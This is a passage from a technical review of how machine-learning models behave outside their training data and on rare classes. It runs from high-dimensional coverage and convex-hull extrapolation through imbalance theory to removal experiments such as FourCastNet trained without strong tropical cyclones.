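The pump's grid has two features and 100 cells. Each additional feature with ten bands multiplies the number of cells by ten, so ten features give 10¹⁰ cells. The 10,000 records can fill at most one cell in a million, even if they cover every band of every feature.

Assuming that the target function is smooth does not remove the problem of regions with no training data. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) gives a training-set size that is enough for a nearest-neighbour method to reach an average error of ε on a smooth function. This size is roughly proportional to 1/ε^(d+2), where d is the number of features. Halving ε therefore multiplies it by about 16 with two features and about 4,096 with ten.

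Measuring how far the data seen in use differs from the training data also becomes harder with many features, because two samples from the same distribution can appear far apart. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* notes that, with N records and d features, this spurious distance shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). With ten features, halving it takes 1,024 times as many records. The paper corrects for this by measuring the distance between two halves of the same sample and subtracting it.

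These figures assume that the data spread through every dimension, but real features often depend on one another. If load and speed determine the pump's other eight readings, the data lie on a two-dimensional surface inside the ten-dimensional space and can never fall in most of the 10¹⁰ cells.

### The dispute over the convex hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training set. The paper cites a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point is likely to be inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100.

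They found the same pattern in images. They converted each image into an embedding of 512 numbers with a pre-trained network, picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random, and measured the share of test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Dataset | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
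| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues concluded that current models extrapolate all the time and often do it well. They called for a geometric definition of extrapolation that corresponds better to performance.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued that earlier work had calculated the convex hull of the training data in the wrong space. For example, no point on a circle is inside the convex hull of other points on the circle, even if it has close neighbours on both sides. Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR, then used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull.

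The compression itself may account for some of this result. Balestriero and colleagues tested eight other compression methods on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies inside the convex hull of the others, but the resulting two-dimensional maps made the corners look like interpolated points.

When Bonnasse-Gahot compressed each image to 16 numbers, only about half of the test images were inside the convex hull of the training images. Distance to the nearest training image then predicted correct classification much more reliably than hull membership did.

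The hull is therefore a poor notion of coverage in high dimensions, because membership depends on the choice of coordinates and is only weakly related to error. Extrapolation beyond the hull is routine, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that it occurs even when training and test data come from the same distribution. In these image experiments, too, the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so good accuracy outside the hull is no evidence that a model will work outside the support.

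For the pump, the hull remains useful, because load is a single feature with a clear meaning.

### How models behave far from their data

A model still makes predictions in regions with no training data, and its design largely determines them. Pfister and Bühlmann note that models built from decision trees, such as random forests, extrapolate as a constant. Many neural networks instead extrapolate linearly.

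In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that along any straight path away from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant, with the difference shrinking in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitesimal steps. In experiments with finite networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output beyond the training range.

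A centrifugal pump draws power roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed. Suppose the training data stop at 80% of full speed, where the power is 51% of its maximum. At full speed, a random forest would still predict about 51%, and a ReLU network that continued at the curve's final slope would predict about 90%.

Xu and colleagues also proved that these networks can extrapolate correctly if the true relation is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one feature was constant or some features had values of only one sign. The data can also miss some directions when certain combinations of features never occur, as when every camel in a set of photographs is in a desert.

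### Structure that justifies extrapolation

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* states, as a general condition for extrapolation, that any two candidate functions that agree on the support of the training distribution must agree everywhere. When this condition holds, a model can in principle be right at any distance from its training data.

An analytic function equals its own power series near every point of its domain. If two analytic functions agree exactly on an open part of a connected domain, they agree on all of it. *ANGLE* (2026), which presents a method for predicting angles, relies on this property. But noisy data cannot establish exact agreement, and approximate agreement is not enough. For example, the sine and its Taylor polynomial are both analytic and stay within 0.01 of each other on the training range, yet they diverge far outside it. In practice, extrapolation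 therefore needs a more specific assumption than analyticity.

Symmetry is one assumption that can help a model generalise to regions with no training data. If changing an input in a certain way leaves the correct answer the same, engineers can use that change to convert an input outside the training data into one inside it, such as a shaft angle of 370° into 10°. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* does this for the sine function by replacing x with the pair (sin x, cos x), which puts inputs from outside the training range on the same circle as those inside it. The same replacement would give wrong answers if the data came from a function that doesn't repeat, such as a polynomial.

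An additive model can predict combinations of inputs that are missing from its training data. Suppose vibration is the sum of one part that depends on load and another that depends on speed. If raising the load adds 1.0 mm/s and raising the speed adds 0.5 mm/s, raising both adds 1.5 mm/s, even if no record contains that combination. Such a model could predict vibration in the pump's 20 empty cells at lower load, but not above 80% load, where there are no records to show how load affects vibration.

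*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) addresses a harder version of this problem, in which features can interact. Its training data vary one feature at a time, with the others held at zero, and the model must predict outcomes for every combination. Because two features never change together in the training data, the method uses the whole distribution of outcomes at each training input.

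*SEDGE* (2026) proves that data on two attributes can determine what happens when both are present, even if they never occur together in the data, provided that each attribute affects a separate set of features. For example, if worn bearings affect only vibration and leaking seals affect only pressure, engineers can predict the readings of a pump with both faults. The paper also describes a case in which the data do not determine the distribution of a feature when both attributes are present.

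For rules that process a sequence step by step, short examples can determine the answers for sequences of any length. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li about finite automata, simple machines that read one symbol at a time and are always in one of q states. The labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 are enough to identify the machine. With five states and two symbols, that is 510 strings. For some richer classes of rules, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient example length.

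These theorems show that the data determine the answer, but a given training method may still fail to learn it. For example, the small language models that learned two-digit addition failed on three-digit sums even though their training data covered every local rule.

Physical laws can supply the shape of a function beyond the training data. If the engineers give the network the cube of the pump's speed as an input, power becomes a linear function of that input, which is the kind of relation a ReLU network can extrapolate. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that some graph neural networks succeed on larger graphs than they were trained on because their designers built the nonlinear steps of the task into the network or its inputs.

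A law justifies extrapolation only where the same mechanism applies. Pfister and Bühlmann give two contrasting examples: a laboratory measurement of gravity can be used to plan a rocket launch, but the results of a drug trial in adults may not apply to infants, whose response involves a mechanism that researchers do not fully understand. If the pump starts to cavitate (form vapour bubbles in the liquid) at 90% load, the cube law may stop holding, and this may not be predictable from records below 80%.

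## What theory says about rare classes

Models often do badly on rare classes even though, unlike empty regions, these classes have some training examples. Theorists have identified four separate mechanisms. The decision threshold that minimises errors shifts in favour of common classes, overfitting reduces accuracy more on rare classes, strong regularisation can make a model treat several rare classes as one, and gradient descent takes longer to learn rare classes. Changing the threshold can undo some of this damage, but fixing the rest requires more examples of the rare classes or a change in training.

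### How the ideal threshold moves

Suppose the pump monitor combines its readings into a single score x. Scores on normal records follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores on fault records follow a curve of the same shape with a mean of D, so a larger D means that the readings separate the classes better. Suppose also that the engineers know both curves exactly, so no error comes from a lack of data.

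If r is the imbalance ratio, a record with score x is more likely to be a fault than normal only if the fault curve is more than r times as high as the normal curve at x. The ratio of the two heights is exp(Dx − D²/2), so a monitor that makes as few errors as possible reports a fault when

Dx − D²/2 > ln r, or equivalently x > D/2 + ln(r)/D.

With balanced classes, ln r is zero and the threshold is halfway between the two means. As r grows, the threshold moves towards the fault mean and eventually past it. The monitor misses every fault that scores below the threshold. Fault scores have a mean of D, so the share of faults missed is

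Φ(−D/2 + ln(r)/D),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. The share of normal records that raise a false alarm is Φ(−D/2 − ln(r)/D).

| Normal records per fault | Faults missed (D = 2) | Total error (D = 2) | Faults missed (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 15.9% | 2% |
| 9 | 54% | 7.0% | 7% |
| 99 | 90% | 0.95% | 20% |
| 999 | 99% | 0.10% | 39% |

At the pump's ratio of 99 to 1, the ideal monitor with D = 2 misses about 90% of faults. This is correct if all errors count equally. At a score of 2, which is the average for a fault, the fault curve is 7.4 times as high as the normal one. But normal records are 99 times as common, so the odds are still about 13 to 1 that the pump is normal.

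In 10,000 records with 100 faults, this monitor would miss about 90 faults and raise about five false alarms. With the threshold halfway between the means, it would miss 16 faults but raise about 1,570 false alarms. The better choice depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. If it is c times as bad, the engineers should replace r with r/c in the threshold formula. At c = 99, the threshold returns to the halfway point.

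Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, derive the same formula for missed cases, with an extra factor for the number of records per feature. They also wrongly state that the ideal classifier's total error grows with imbalance. At an imbalance of 99 to 1, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong on 1% of records, so the ideal monitor is wrong on at most 1%.

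A ratio r that does little harm in one application can do serious harm in another. The ideal monitor misses half of all faults when ln r = D²/2, which gives a ratio of about 7 for D = 2 and about 3,000 for D = 4.

### Why overfitting costs the rare class more

In practice, engineers don't know the two curves and have to estimate a boundary from their records. If there are many features relative to the number of records, the model can fit accidents of the training set that won't recur in new data. Researchers had often observed that this overfitting harms minority classes more, and Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) explained why for linear classifiers in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*.

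A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results and a constant β₀ to get a score. It predicts the minority class if the score is positive. Lyu and colleagues assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with its mean at a distance ‖μ‖ from the midpoint between the two means, so the means are D = 2‖μ‖ apart. They mainly study the support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the widest margin, where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training record. With enough features, some boundary nearly always separates all the training records by class, even if the classes overlap.

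One simulation used 10,000 records with 4,000 features, a minority share of 15% and ‖μ‖ = 1.75. On new data, the scores of each class followed a bell curve, and the two curves overlapped. On the training data, the same curves stopped at the margin. All the records that would otherwise have fallen short of the margin lay exactly on it, so the classifier made no training errors. More than half of the minority records lay on the margin, a much larger share than for the majority.

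The error rate on new records is higher for the minority class because both classes share a limited capacity for overfitting. The classifier can push training records out to the margin, but the average squared push over all records has an upper limit, which rises with the number of features per record. If the minority class makes up 15% of the records, pushing each of its records by one unit adds 0.15 to this average, while doing the same for the majority adds 0.85. The widest margin therefore comes from placing the boundary close to the minority class and pushing its training records back across it. New minority records are not pushed, so many fall on the wrong side.

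The theory gives the error rates on new data as

minority error = Φ(−ρ‖μ‖ − β₀) and majority error = Φ(−ρ‖μ‖ + β₀).

Here ρ measures how closely the learned weights align with the true direction from one class mean to the other, and it equals 1 when they align perfectly. The constant β₀ is negative when the minority class is the positive one, which raises the minority error and lowers the majority error. Setting ρ = 1 and β₀ = −ln(r)/D recovers the ideal classifier's error rates. Overfitting also lowers ρ, which makes both classes harder to recognise. For ‖μ‖ = 1.75 and β₀ = 0, the error is 4% at ρ = 1 and 15% at ρ = 0.6.

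The theory assumes Gaussian data, but Lyu and colleagues found similar pile-ups on three real datasets: gene activity in blood cells (20% minority class), photographs (10%) and film reviews (2%). For the photographs and reviews, they trained the linear classifier on the output of a pre-trained neural network, a common approach when data is limited.

Mor and Carmon (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, for problems with several classes and far more features than records. In their model, the weights for each class combine training records from all the classes. A rare class contributes few records, so noise from records in the majority classes dominates its weights.

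### How several rare classes can become one

A monitor that has to name the type of fault can also fail by giving identical outputs for different rare faults. This can happen in neural networks, whose last layer turns an internal representation of each record into one score per class. When the classes are balanced, long training tends to draw the representations of each class to a single point and to space these points evenly, which researchers call neural collapse.

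Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, analysed the effect of rare classes on a simplified network in which training can set each example's representation freely, within a limit on overall size. Above a certain imbalance ratio, the last-layer weights of all the rare classes become the same, an effect they named minority collapse. They then trained real networks on photographs from seven common classes and three rare ones, and the rare classes' weights merged at close to the predicted ratio.

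The cause is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that engineers add to the loss to limit overfitting. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold for a similar simplified network, in which the penalty also applies to the representations. Suppose there are N examples in total, and each of k rare classes has n_B of them. Starting from identical outputs for the rare classes, suppose training raises each rare example's score for its own class by a small amount ε relative to the other rare classes. The average loss falls by about (k − 1)·ε·n_B/N. The penalty rises by (k − 1)·λ·ε·√n_B, where λ is the strength of the regularisation. If the penalty rises by more than the loss falls, the outputs stay identical, so minority collapse occurs when

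λ > √n_B / N.

With five classes of 500 examples and five of 100, N is 3,000 and the threshold is 10/3,000, or about 0.0033. Hong and Ling trained an image network on photographs in these proportions at many values of λ, and the outputs for the five rare classes merged at 0.0033, as predicted. Their theory was less accurate about the value of λ at which all the classes merge. With three common classes and seven rare ones, it predicted 0.0102, but the network's outputs merged somewhere between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

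Even a moderate imbalance can cause collapse. With λ fixed at 0.005 and 100 examples in each of the five rare classes, collapse began when the common classes reached about 300 examples each, a ratio of 3. Enlarging the whole dataset at the same ratio can make collapse more likely, because √n_B/N shrinks as the dataset grows. Hong and Ling prove that the effects of imbalance fade with more data if λ falls in proportion to 1/N, though the rate they prove is slow, at 1/log N.

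Later work has extended the result. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) derives a separate threshold for each class when representations contain no negative numbers, as in many common networks. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that minority collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar examples close together.

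The main objection is that many networks are trained with regularisation too weak to cause collapse. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) proves that collapse does not occur at any finite imbalance ratio if the regularisation is weak enough, which agrees with Hong and Ling's formula. It also notes that a collapsed network cannot have zero training error, because a network that gives two classes identical outputs must get at least one of them wrong. Engineers can therefore rule out collapse by checking the training accuracy of each rare class.

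A network that passes this check may still fail on new data. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained networks to zero training error on photographs from five common and five rare classes, with a ratio of 100 to 1. One network misclassified 98.1% of test images from the rare classes, compared with 13.8% when the training data were balanced. On handwritten digits, the same kind of network misclassified 6.2% of rare-class test images at the same ratio. Overfitting can explain these errors, but minority collapse cannot. The difference between the datasets fits the earlier finding that imbalance does less harm when the classes are easy to separate.

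### Why gradient descent learns rare classes late

Gradient descent reduces the average loss over all the training examples, so a class that makes up 1% of the data has little influence on each step. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy problem. Each class k has one parameter w_k, which should be zero, and a loss of w_k²/2. Training minimises the average of these losses, weighted by each class's share π_k of the data. With a step size of α, the parameter after t steps is

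w_k(t) = (1 − απ_k)ᵗ · w_k(0).

For the pump, with α = 1, the parameter for normal records shrinks to 1% of its starting value in one step, while the parameter for faults takes about 458 steps to shrink as much. Larger steps would shrink the fault parameter faster but make the parameter for normal records overshoot. With α = 3, it would nearly double in size at every step.

Adam, the optimiser commonly used for language models, is less sensitive to class frequency. It divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. The factor π_k affects both the gradient and this estimate, so it largely cancels out. Kunstner and colleagues analysed sign descent, a simpler stand-in for Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient.

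One proven result applies to a model in which all examples of a class are identical and training takes infinitesimally small steps. With gradient descent, the loss on class k falls in proportion to 1/(π_k·t), where π_k is the class's frequency and t is training time, so a class that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long to reach the same loss. With sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the class's frequency.

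The effect is largest in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Each token in the vocabulary is a class. Most are rare, but together the rare ones make up much of the text. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on tokens of every frequency.

They reproduced the gap with images by adding about 10,000 new classes of five images each to a dataset of handwritten digits. The new classes made up half of the data, and gradient descent made almost no progress on them. The gap also appeared when every step used the whole dataset, so it is not caused by small random batches missing rare classes. These experiments mainly measured training loss, and faster training does not guarantee better predictions on new data. In a two-class problem like the pump's,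 slow learning on faults is also easy to miss in the average loss, because faults are only 1% of the records.

*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to minorities that nobody has labelled, such as cracked impellers within the pump's fault class. It analyses an initial phase in which training cannot favour any possible minority group of a given influence, ψ, over the rest of the data. This influence is roughly proportional to the group's share of the examples. The paper's upper limits on the length of the phase grow as 1/ψ² for gradient descent, 1/ψ for sign descent and only log(1/ψ) for Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss but is impractical for large networks. If ψ falls to a tenth of its value, the limit grows about 100-fold for gradient descent and 10-fold for sign descent. Because these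 are upper limits, they do not prove that sign descent is faster on every problem.

The 1/ψ limit also applies to spectral descent, a simplified version of the newer optimiser Muon. Muon treats the weights as a matrix and evens out the strength of the directions in each update, so common patterns do not dominate. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes 2025 research in which Muon learned rare classes better than Adam and matched it on frequent ones. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) found that Muon was more accurate than AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on an imbalanced set of handwritten digits.

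Lezane and colleagues compared the optimisers on three tasks. The first was to distinguish one type of forest from all others, with aspen forest as a hidden minority of 1.6%. AdamW correctly classified 63.9% of the aspen records and gradient descent 51.4%, while their accuracy on the majority differed by less than three points. In a small language model, the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens rose and then fell with AdamW and Muon, but rose throughout with gradient descent. On photographs with a reduced number of cars, Muon and AdamW were ahead during the first 30 iterations, but all three optimisers reached 99% accuracy on both groups after iteration 40, so the choice of optimiser on that task affected only how soon the network learned the rare class.

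Some of the delay remains when networks are trained with Adam. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, used Adam to train networks on 30 imbalanced two-class datasets. Accuracy on the majority class reached 99% within three passes through the training data. Accuracy on the minority class typically fell to zero at first, because the networks assigned nearly every example to the majority class, and recovered later.

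One exception was a dataset with a ratio of 110 to 1 but well-separated classes, where the network learned both classes at the same pace. The number of minority examples also mattered. A dataset with a ratio of 36 to 1 and only seven minority examples showed the initial drop, but a much larger one with a ratio of 42 to 1 did not.

### What a new threshold can repair

For the ideal monitor, the engineers can change only the threshold. Lowering it from 3.30 to 1 cuts the share of missed faults from 90% to 16% without retraining. More fault records would not help, because the engineers already know both curves. To reduce both missed faults and false alarms, they would need better readings, such as from an extra sensor that increases D.

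Moving the threshold only partly corrects an overfitted classifier. Lyu and colleagues analyse a common correction that requires a wider margin for the minority class than for the majority. They prove that it changes β₀ but not the direction of the learned weights, so it is equivalent to moving the threshold. The best setting makes β₀ zero and gives both classes an error of Φ(−ρ‖μ‖). Reducing this remaining error requires more records per feature, a larger minority share or classes that are easier to separate.

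They also identify when moving the threshold is worthwhile. Let q be the number of features per minority record, and let s = ‖μ‖² be the strength of the signal. As the number of features grows, there are three cases:

| Features per minority record | With the usual threshold | With the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| q far below s | Both error rates approach zero | No adjustment needed |
| q between s and s² | The classifier misses nearly all minority cases | Both error rates approach zero |
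| q far above s² | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |

In the last case, the engineers need more minority records or fewer features. For example, if the monitor uses 1,000 vibration frequencies as features and has 100 fault records, q is 10. Collecting 900 more fault records would reduce q to 1.

Moving the threshold also leaves the predicted probabilities unreliable. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, calibration worsened as imbalance increased, even with the best setting. An operator who needs to know how likely a fault is would have to recalibrate the scores separately.

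Repeating the fault records cannot replace collecting new ones. A support vector machine that already separates all the training records will draw the same boundary if each fault record appears 99 times. Mor and Carmon explain that reweighting and resampling have little effect on models flexible enough to reach zero training loss, since the loss is then zero whatever the weights. Logit adjustment does work in their model. After training, it shifts each class's score by an amount based on the logarithm of the class's size, which is another way of moving the threshold.

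Longer training or a different optimiser can also remedy slow learning, but the model may still have too few examples to generalise from. Mustapha and colleagues' networks eventually fitted the minority examples almost perfectly, but usually recognised new ones much less well than majority examples.

No threshold can separate classes that have collapsed into one, because their outputs are identical. Weaker regularisation or more examples can prevent the collapse. With five common classes of 500 examples each and λ = 0.004, Hong and Ling's formula predicts that five rare classes will collapse if they have 100 examples each but not if they have 200. Hong and Ling suggest using the formula to decide how often to repeat rare examples, since copies can also help, if only by keeping the outputs distinct.

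Reweighting can also prevent collapse in some models. In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) average the loss within each class before averaging across classes, so every class counts equally. They prove that the minimum of this loss has the same evenly spaced pattern as with balanced data, whatever the imbalance ratio. This does not contradict Mor and Carmon, because Li and colleagues fix the length of the weights and representations, which keeps the loss above zero. Their proof describes the training minimum and does not show that test errors fall. It also requires at least one example of every class, because if several classes have none, their last-layer weights still coincide.

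## Experiments that leave a region out of the training data

Theory explains why a model can go wrong in a region with no training data, but it doesn't predict how a particular model will behave there. Researchers can find out by deliberately creating a gap, as in the test that withholds the pump's records between 70% and 80% load.

### How a removal experiment works

Suppose the 70–80% load band contains 100 of the pump's 10,000 records. The engineers set aside 20 of the 100 for testing and train three models to predict vibration. They train the full model on the other 9,980 records and the gap model on only the 9,900 from outside the band. The control model's training set also has 9,900 records, but it includes the remaining 80 from the band and omits 80 others, chosen at random.

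If the gap model does worse than the full model, it could be because the region is missing or because there is less training data. Comparing the gap model with the control model distinguishes these explanations. Losing 80 records will hardly matter in the pump example, but in some experiments the withheld region makes up a quarter of the data.

The omitted region also has to be absent from any earlier training data, which is uncertain if the network starts from pre-trained weights, as in the bird experiment by Ahammed and colleagues. Results far from the training data can depend on a network's random starting weights, so researchers should train several copies, each with different starting weights.

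The difficulty of the test depends on which region is left out. In materials science, *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) uses tests that leave out one chemical element, a whole period or group of the periodic table, or one type of crystal structure. A model that predicts well when one element is left out of its training data could still fail when a whole group is left out.

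Removal experiments began on simple systems. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe one from 2019 in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. It used the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. A neural network trained on all of the system's typical states reproduced it almost perfectly, but when some of those states were left out of the training data, the network did very poorly on them.

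### A weather model that never saw a strong tropical storm

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a removal experiment on FourCastNet, a full-scale neural network weather model. FourCastNet takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in produces a forecast several days long. The training data come from the years 1979–2015 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

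The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues treated a storm in ERA5 as Category 5, the strongest class, if its pressure stayed below 970 hectopascals (hPa) for at least 12 hours. They built five training sets:

| Training set | What they removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics |
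| Random removal | As many samples, with the same seasonal mix, but none containing a strong storm |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic storms | Samples with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The 988 hPa limit roughly corresponds to removing Categories 3 to 5, and it reduced the second training set by a quarter. Part of the training required the network to predict two steps ahead, so Sun and colleagues also removed the two samples before each strong-storm sample. Otherwise the storm could have appeared as a training target.

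The researchers trained five networks on each of the five training sets, starting each network from different random weights. Training each network took about a week on four GPUs, so all 25 took roughly 700 GPU-days. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023. They ran every network from 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

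One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, which intensified rapidly in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random-removal networks had Lee's pressure dropping below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days. In a later SIAM News article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues give the storm's pressure in ERA5 as 960 hPa.

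The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill for the first day. As the real pressure approached 988 hPa, their predicted intensification slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely went below 980 hPa, about 8 hPa past the edge of their training data. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than anything in training, they predicted that it would weaken towards pressures within the training range. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

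Removing a random quarter of the training data made little difference to the forecasts as long as the strong storms remained. Networks trained this way forecast the storms about as well as networks trained on all the data, though both somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The failure therefore came from which samples were missing rather than how many.

The failure did not show in the usual test scores. The networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker tropical storms. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, because storms are steered by large-scale winds, which are not rare. Their forecasts showed a plausible, moderate storm, so a forecaster would have had no reason to distrust them. This makes this kind of error more dangerous than an obviously absurd prediction.

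These networks' training data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, where cyclones form by a different process. In the tropics, winds strengthen markedly as pressure falls, but in the middle latitudes the link is much looser, and low pressure often comes with light winds. Sun and colleagues argue that this difference is why the mid-latitude storms did not help. Checking each variable separately would have shown low pressures in the training data and missed the gap.

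They also tested whether the networks failed because their forecasts broke a law of physics. In a real tropical cyclone, the pressure gradient approximately balances the forces from the storm's rotation and the Earth's. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the networks trained on the full data violated this balance about as badly as forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms. Both groups share this fault, so it can't explain why only the second group missed the storms.

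The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it was publicly available and took less compute to train than newer models. They expect similar models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they describe this as speculation. They also note that other kinds of extreme weather may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

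### Learning from storms in another ocean

The networks trained without strong storms from only one ocean basin did much better in that basin than the networks trained without strong storms from any basin. They predicted that every tested storm there would intensify, and for many storms they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as the networks trained on all the data.

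A companion study, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), calls this "translocation", which it defines as learning from comparable or stronger events with similar dynamics in other regions. It uses "extrapolation" only for learning from weaker events of the same kind. By these definitions, FourCastNet translocated to some extent but did not extrapolate to Category 5. Translocation was not guaranteed, because the input data implicitly reveal location and the networks could have tied what they learned about strong storms to one region.

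The transfer was incomplete, and the reason is unclear. Sun and colleagues suggest that these networks did worse than the full ones because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. That is plausible for the Western Pacific, which supplied about 51% of the strong-storm samples, but less convincing for the North Atlantic, which supplied only about 9%. The random-removal networks don't test this explanation, because they kept every strong storm. A suitable control would remove the same number of strong storms at random from all the basins.

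Translocation is harder to establish without retraining. The companion study suggests that it helped another weather model, GraphCast, forecast Dubai's record rain in 2024, but did not test this by retraining GraphCast without similar storms in other regions, which would have been too expensive.

*FAST-ML* (2026) combines physical equations with machine learning to forecast storm intensity. After training only on North Atlantic storms, the model also kept its skill on storms in the Eastern Pacific. Its equations apply in both oceans, so this is weaker evidence about what a network can learn from data alone.

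### Models that went beyond their training range

Although FourCastNet had difficulty near 988 hPa, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) report in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* that a machine-learning climate model generated extremes outside the range of its ERA5 training data. These extremes may not be realistic. To estimate very rare events, Paciorek and Cooley assume that the model imitates real weather well, and they call for more investigation before anyone relies on it for this purpose.

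Generative models, which produce many possible outcomes instead of one best guess, might better handle extremes that were left out of their training data. According to Messori and colleagues, almost all evaluations on record-breaking weather have used models that give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which tends to smooth out extremes.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model of rainfall in southeast Texas without the 96 storm sequences that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the opening hours of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 versions. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the versions were within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak.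 This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

The result is encouraging but weak. Tsao and colleagues had no control in which data were removed at random, and they instructed the model to produce an extreme storm. FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme, which is the harder part of a forecast. The rainfall model also tends to make storms too wet. For Harvey, the median version produced 268 mm of rain on two Houston watersheds in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. The paper's numbers need an independent check, because it gives two different sets of figures for the same test of flood coverage and uses constructed examples to compare its model with a rival.

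Researchers can also simulate a test region. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested a machine-learning ocean model on a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago. That climate was absent from training, but it differed from the training data mainly in the average pattern of conditions at the sea surface, and few individual values were far outside the training range. The model reproduced the large-scale climate, the seasons and the ocean's variability, but did poorly on interactions deep in the ocean. As with FourCastNet, ordinary scores were a poor guide, because training that improved the mean squared error did not always improve results on the ancient climate.

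### Programs with unfamiliar structure or behaviour

Nobody can list every possible storm, so the edge of the training data in weather datasets is always somewhat uncertain. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem with an artificial task. A model receives 1,000 numbers x, each paired with a hidden program's output for that number, and has to write a program that gives the same outputs. The hidden programs are formulas such as x·sin(x) − exp(cos(x)), with up to six operations chosen from basic arithmetic, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root.

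Voigt and colleagues enumerated the possible programs and kept about 7 million. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on a million of these at a time and tested them on 1,000 others. The networks started from random weights, so no earlier training could have filled gaps in the training data.

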